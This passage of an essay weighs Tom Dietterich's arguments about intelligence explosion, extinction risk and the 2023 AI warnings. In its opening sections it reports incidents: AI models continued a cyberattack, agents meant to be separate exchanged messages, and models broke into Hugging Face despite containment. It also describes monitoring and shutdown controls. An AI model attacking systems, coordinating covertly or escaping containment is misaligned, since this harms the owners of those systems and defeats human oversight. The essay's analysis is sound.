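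None of these cases is an example of his fourth step, though, because no model designed a successor and supplied it with computing power. Anthropic reported that the models in its cybersecurity incidents kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, though they sometimes tried to stop the task, and that they did not hide their actions or work with other agents. It still called the behaviour misaligned. When its researchers edited one transcript to add stronger signs that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still went on with the attack. OpenAI's July case is less reassuring about coordination, because agents that were supposed to be separate exchanged messages.

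### Who can stop it?

People still allocate the computing power, and they can take it away. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and decided not to resume training the model that had made the outside contact. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a research model's output now stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, even if the central system that handles this fails. This is good evidence for Dietterich's view that the people who run the machines stay in control. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to act, and in September most of the delay came after a person had seen the alert.

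OpenAI has in effect adopted his advice for models in training. It does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm at that stage, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. Limiting resources is possible, but it has become a demanding engineering job that requires several layers of barriers, constant attempts by the company's strongest models to break them, and monitoring of everything that frontier models do. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that rapid progress has "outpaced several practices" for managing risk and overseeing frontier models.

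Preventing an explosion also depends on people wanting to prevent it. An explosion could proceed with a human approving every new generation, if each one is useful and a competitor is about to approve its own. The approvals would slow it but not stop it. Pachocki, in Mowshowitz's summary, said that OpenAI would hold back further scaling unilaterally if necessary but could not solve the problem alone, and called for international coordination. OpenAI has since promised to advocate for common international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop. Dietterich had dismissed regulating automated design as difficult to enforce, but he did not address the same difficulty with limits on autonomy and resources, which arises once many companies and governments have to observe them.

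### What Dietterich conceded

Dietterich argued against alarm in this essay, but he conceded a good deal to the other side. Although he expected nearly all of a system's offspring to fail, he wrote that with enough reproduction and variation "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion". He did not rely on complexity to prevent one, or argue that a system that completed all four steps would be safe.

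He also set a condition stricter than a limit on resources. People should understand the new knowledge and abilities before devoting large resources to using them, and must not give autonomy to systems "that we do not understand and that we cannot control". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* made a related demand in September 2026, that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). The company admitted that it would be hard to make these safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

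## What did he object to in the 2023 warnings, and what has he said since?

In July 2023 Dietterich called talk of existential threats a distraction and compared that year's two public warnings about AI to fundraising letters. His remarks came in a conversation with five other researchers, published as AIhub's *AI risks, pause letters and the ensuing discourse* (2023). He spoke only twice, and briefly, so most of his arguments are a sentence or two long. His concern about cybersecurity has held up. His other arguments are weaker, and the best-known one is about the motives of the people who gave the warnings, not whether the warnings are true.

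### The two warnings

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. It described an "out-of-control race" between labs, raised questions about propaganda and lost jobs, and asked whether humanity should build minds that might eventually replace it. Its demands included new regulators, liability for harm, and watermarks to help people tell real material from synthetic.

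The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May, saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not propose a pause or any particular law. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

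Dietterich's name is not among the hundreds that the Center displays under the extinction statement, though the display is only part of the full list. He described both the statement and the pause letter as "signed by bunches of people", which suggests he signed neither. People close to him did sign the extinction statement, including Eric Horvitz, his co-author in 2015; Bart Selman, who chaired the AAAI's 2008–09 panel with Horvitz; and Prasad Tadepalli, a colleague at Oregon State.

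### The AAAI presidents' letter

Dietterich did sign a letter that 19 current, past and incoming presidents of the AAAI published in April 2023, between the two warnings, to offer what they called "a balanced perspective". They begin with the benefits of AI, from cancer screening to predicting protein structures, and then list their concerns about errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, new tools for "bad actors", and effects on jobs.

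The presidents wanted governments to pay for academic research on large models, "insightfully regulate applications" and stop criminal uses. They wanted companies to give university researchers access to their models and to be open about their work on safety. The presidents did not mention extinction, loss of control or a pause. They came closest when they called for the AAAI to keep studying "both the short-term and longer-term effects of AI".

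That is milder than what Dietterich and Horvitz wrote in October 2015, when they asked computer scientists to investigate every way people might lose control of AI. But 19 people had to agree on the wording, and at least three of them (Horvitz, Selman and Alan Mackworth) also signed the extinction statement, so the omission is poor evidence of what any one of them thought about extinction. The July conversation is much better evidence of Dietterich's own view.

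### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Dietterich said he agreed with Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of large language models, that talk of existential threats was "a distraction and a diversion" from more immediate ones. This complaint was common that summer. *Big bang, low bar* cites a *Nature* editorial that made the same point and a *Washington Post* article that called the danger "purely hypothetical".

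Researchers can test at least part of this complaint because it is a claim about cause and effect. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about either existential threats from AI, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups.

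The participants then scored different harms. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised the score for AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and the score for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18. In the third experiment, the existential score rose by 0.25, but the score for immediate harms did not reliably change.

One result supports Dietterich. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found no such drop. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its results, but they make it hard to believe that a few alarming headlines cause people to stop caring about bias or misinformation.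 Participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

Dietterich, though, was probably thinking of AI researchers, whose time is limited. He wanted them to "think really hard as a community" about new threats. A survey participant can give two dangers a high score, but a ministry with one bill to draft or a foundation with one budget has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI systems as if they were people, makes the same distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's finding as evidence against distraction of individuals, but not as an answer to what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

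There is less evidence about institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the complaint into two steps: talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and the hype then draws attention away from present harms. Each step needs its own evidence. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation of the investment, and may also have caused the talk of extinction. The paper accepts that technology executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract people from present harms, but that doesn't show whether talk of extinction gave them their influence.

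The two warnings also count against Dietterich's argument. The pause letter's signers had asked for a watermark to help people recognise synthetic material, which is a defence against deepfakes, the danger he wanted people to discuss. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks named malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks that people were already dealing with, and asked them to "also" confront extinction. Dietterich's own grant is another counterexample, because a donor who considered AI humanity's biggest existential threat paid for his work on programs that mistake leaves for insects.

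A better reason to worry about the warnings may be that they persuade few people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A message that moves so few people is unlikely to crowd out their other concerns, but it may be a poor use of a campaign's money.

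The distraction argument also assumes that the existential threat is distant, which some researchers no longer believe. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had signed the extinction statement, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". If he is right, loss of control is one of the immediate threats.

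### Are existential risks too hard to assess?

Dietterich next said that "it's very hard to do any assessment of existential threats". He mentioned climate change and synthetic biology as other candidates, asked which were more likely, and answered, "I don't know." This is a fair criticism of the extinction statement, whose signers compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war without giving a probability for any of them. Unlike pandemics, loss of control to a superintelligence has no past cases on record.

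But if Dietterich could not say whether AI was more or less dangerous than synthetic biology, he had no basis for putting it lower on the list. If anything, his uncertainty is a reason to study AI's risks more, as he and Horvitz had asked in 2015.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers reached that conclusion from a similar starting point. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he had always worried more about climate change and did not know how much to worry about extinction from AI. Because the stakes were so high, he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about it, and he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had signed the extinction statement in 2023 and announced in 2026, just after winning a Fields Medal, that he was giving up mathematical research for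 AI safety. Gowers notes that if mathematicians lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

The arithmetic is right, but Dietterich's objection applies to the 0.1. Nobody can measure whether a research institute lowers the risk by that much, by a thousandth of that, or not at all, and the same multiplication would make almost any project look worthwhile if its supporters chose a large enough number. It is a good argument for having some people work on the problem, but a funder can't use it to decide how many.

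Dietterich added that he knew from working with ecologists that "every species goes extinct with probability one", so it was a matter of when. This is true but beside the point, because people disagree about when. Suppose a species has a one-in-a-million chance of dying out each year, or about a 1 in 10,000 chance within a century. If a new technology raises the yearly chance to 1 in 10,000, the chance within a century rises to about 1 in 100. The species dies out eventually in both cases, but anyone alive today would care a great deal about the difference.

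### Deepfakes and cyberattacks

Dietterich was most specific about the dangers he did consider urgent. He said that once machines could pass the Turing test, so that people couldn't tell them from a human in conversation, deepfakes and "all kinds of cybersecurity challenges" were bound to follow. He thought engineers could keep strengthening the interfaces through which programs communicate, although that would be a constant struggle. He thought protecting people from deception would be harder. Criminals had told a woman he knew that they were holding her daughter. She could talk to a synthetic imitation of her daughter's voice, and it took about an hour to discover the truth.

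He regretted not having foreseen this: "I'm just stunned that it didn't occur to me until it happened." He was too hard on himself, since in 2014 he had told GiveWell about bots that spread false stories and programs that pose as bank customers. He had foreseen that machines would deceive people on a large scale, and missed only that they would imitate the voices of people their victims knew.

His regret also weakens his case against the warnings. He said researchers "should have anticipated" deepfakes, but anticipating a danger requires thinking about systems that do not exist yet. Hendrycks had made much the same argument in the press release, noting that the public was not thinking about pandemics before COVID-19.

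Dietterich's emphasis on cybersecurity has held up, but the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 did not fit his categories. In 2023 he had said of the new threats, "I don't think they're existential, they're more cybersecurity". The break-in was certainly a cybersecurity failure and far from existential, but it was also a small loss of control, because the models themselves were the attacker and OpenAI had tried to contain them. He had worried most about criminals who use AI to fool people, whereas these models attacked computers directly and had no criminal behind them. One incident can't show which kind of attack will do more damage, but this one shows that the same work can both secure computers against AI and keep AI under control.

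### The fundraising comparison

Dietterich later discussed the motives of the people behind the warnings. He said that both organisations were funded mainly by donors worried about existential threats, that FLI had an interest in raising money, and that the two texts were "exactly like fundraising letters that I get from politicians". He said he did not personally know the people at companies such as OpenAI, but reported the view of "many critics" that such companies might welcome regulation that kept competitors out. He considered Hinton, Bengio and many others "genuinely concerned", but felt that they might "be being exploited".

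He had some grounds for the remark about donors, since Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project had paid for FLI's grants in 2015. The comparison with politicians' letters is looser, because neither warning includes a request for money. Both include a request for signatures, and FLI's page also has a newsletter form. A long list of famous supporters and a large mailing list would help any organisation that relies on donations, so the comparison has some basis.

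The theory about companies fits the pause letter badly. A pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI from training its next model while rivals caught up. Critics at the time suspected the opposite motive. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that people thought Musk was "trying to slow down the competition", and said Musk had no part in drafting the letter. The theory fits the extinction statement better, because the heads of three leading labs signed it. But the statement is one sentence long and proposes no rules, so it gives little indication of what rules they hoped for.

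Even if Dietterich was right about everyone's interests, that would only make a warning from FLI weak evidence of danger, because FLI would probably issue one whether the danger was large or small. To show that the danger is small, he would have to answer the arguments, and he did not try to do that in this conversation.

The same test would count against Dietterich, who did not mention his FLI grant in the conversation. The grant is a poor reason to doubt his work on anomaly detection, and it cannot explain why he signed the 2015 open letter, since FLI chose its grantees months later. The AAAI presidents had asked governments and companies for research money and access to models, which would benefit university researchers, but that doesn't make their requests wrong.

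Sanmay Das, a George Mason University computer scientist in the same conversation, handled the problem better. He also suspected that money and incentives were distorting the debate, and he did not put AI on a level with nuclear war. But he said that when people he greatly respected signed such a statement, "it does make me question myself". Dietterich granted that Hinton and Bengio were sincere but did not say whether their concern had affected his own opinion.

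### Why people signed

The best evidence on the signers' motives comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter, received 37 replies, and interviewed 21 of those who replied. Almost none had much hope that the letter would lead to a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of it describe. Moshe Vardi of Rice University signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Others signed to make regulators act sooner or to give companies an excuse to slow down.

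They were all alarmed at how fast companies were releasing systems that nobody fully understood. In their summary for Communications of the ACM, the two students list the signers' concerns, which include convincing falsehoods, political manipulation, lost jobs, and people's attachment to chatbots. Dietterich could have written much of this list. It suggests that concern about extinction had not replaced concern about present problems, at least among these signers. However, the sample is small, and those who replied may not be typical.

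These interviews also bear on his remark about exploitation, though they suggest it fits different people. Hinton and Bengio signed a sentence that expressed their own belief in the danger, so it's hard to see how anyone exploited them. Vardi is a more likely case, because readers could take his signature as support for fears he did not hold. This happened to the security expert Bruce Schneier with the extinction statement. Within days of signing, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which he saw as serious risks but no cause for panic, and the headlines about extinction surprised him.

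Even so, "exploited" is too strong. The signers could read both texts before adding their names, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) stated in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, told the students that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that "you weigh it up." Rosman and Vardi both later signed the extinction statement, despite any reservations they had about the letter.

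### Since July 2023

Little that Dietterich has said about extinction risk since then is easy to trace, partly because most of his posts on X can't be read without an account. The international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio chaired, lists him among its senior advisers, but a report with many contributors doesn't show what any one adviser believes. His 2024 article on AI in open worlds is about detecting novelty, the subject of his FLI grant. In March 2026 he was a guest on the podcast *Machine Learning: How Did We Get Here?*. The programme describes his episode, *The Chaotic Evolution of the Field with Tom Dietterich* (2026), as an account of the field's development.

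His most visible intervention of 2026, the announcement of arXiv's penalty for unchecked AI-generated text, concerned a present harm.
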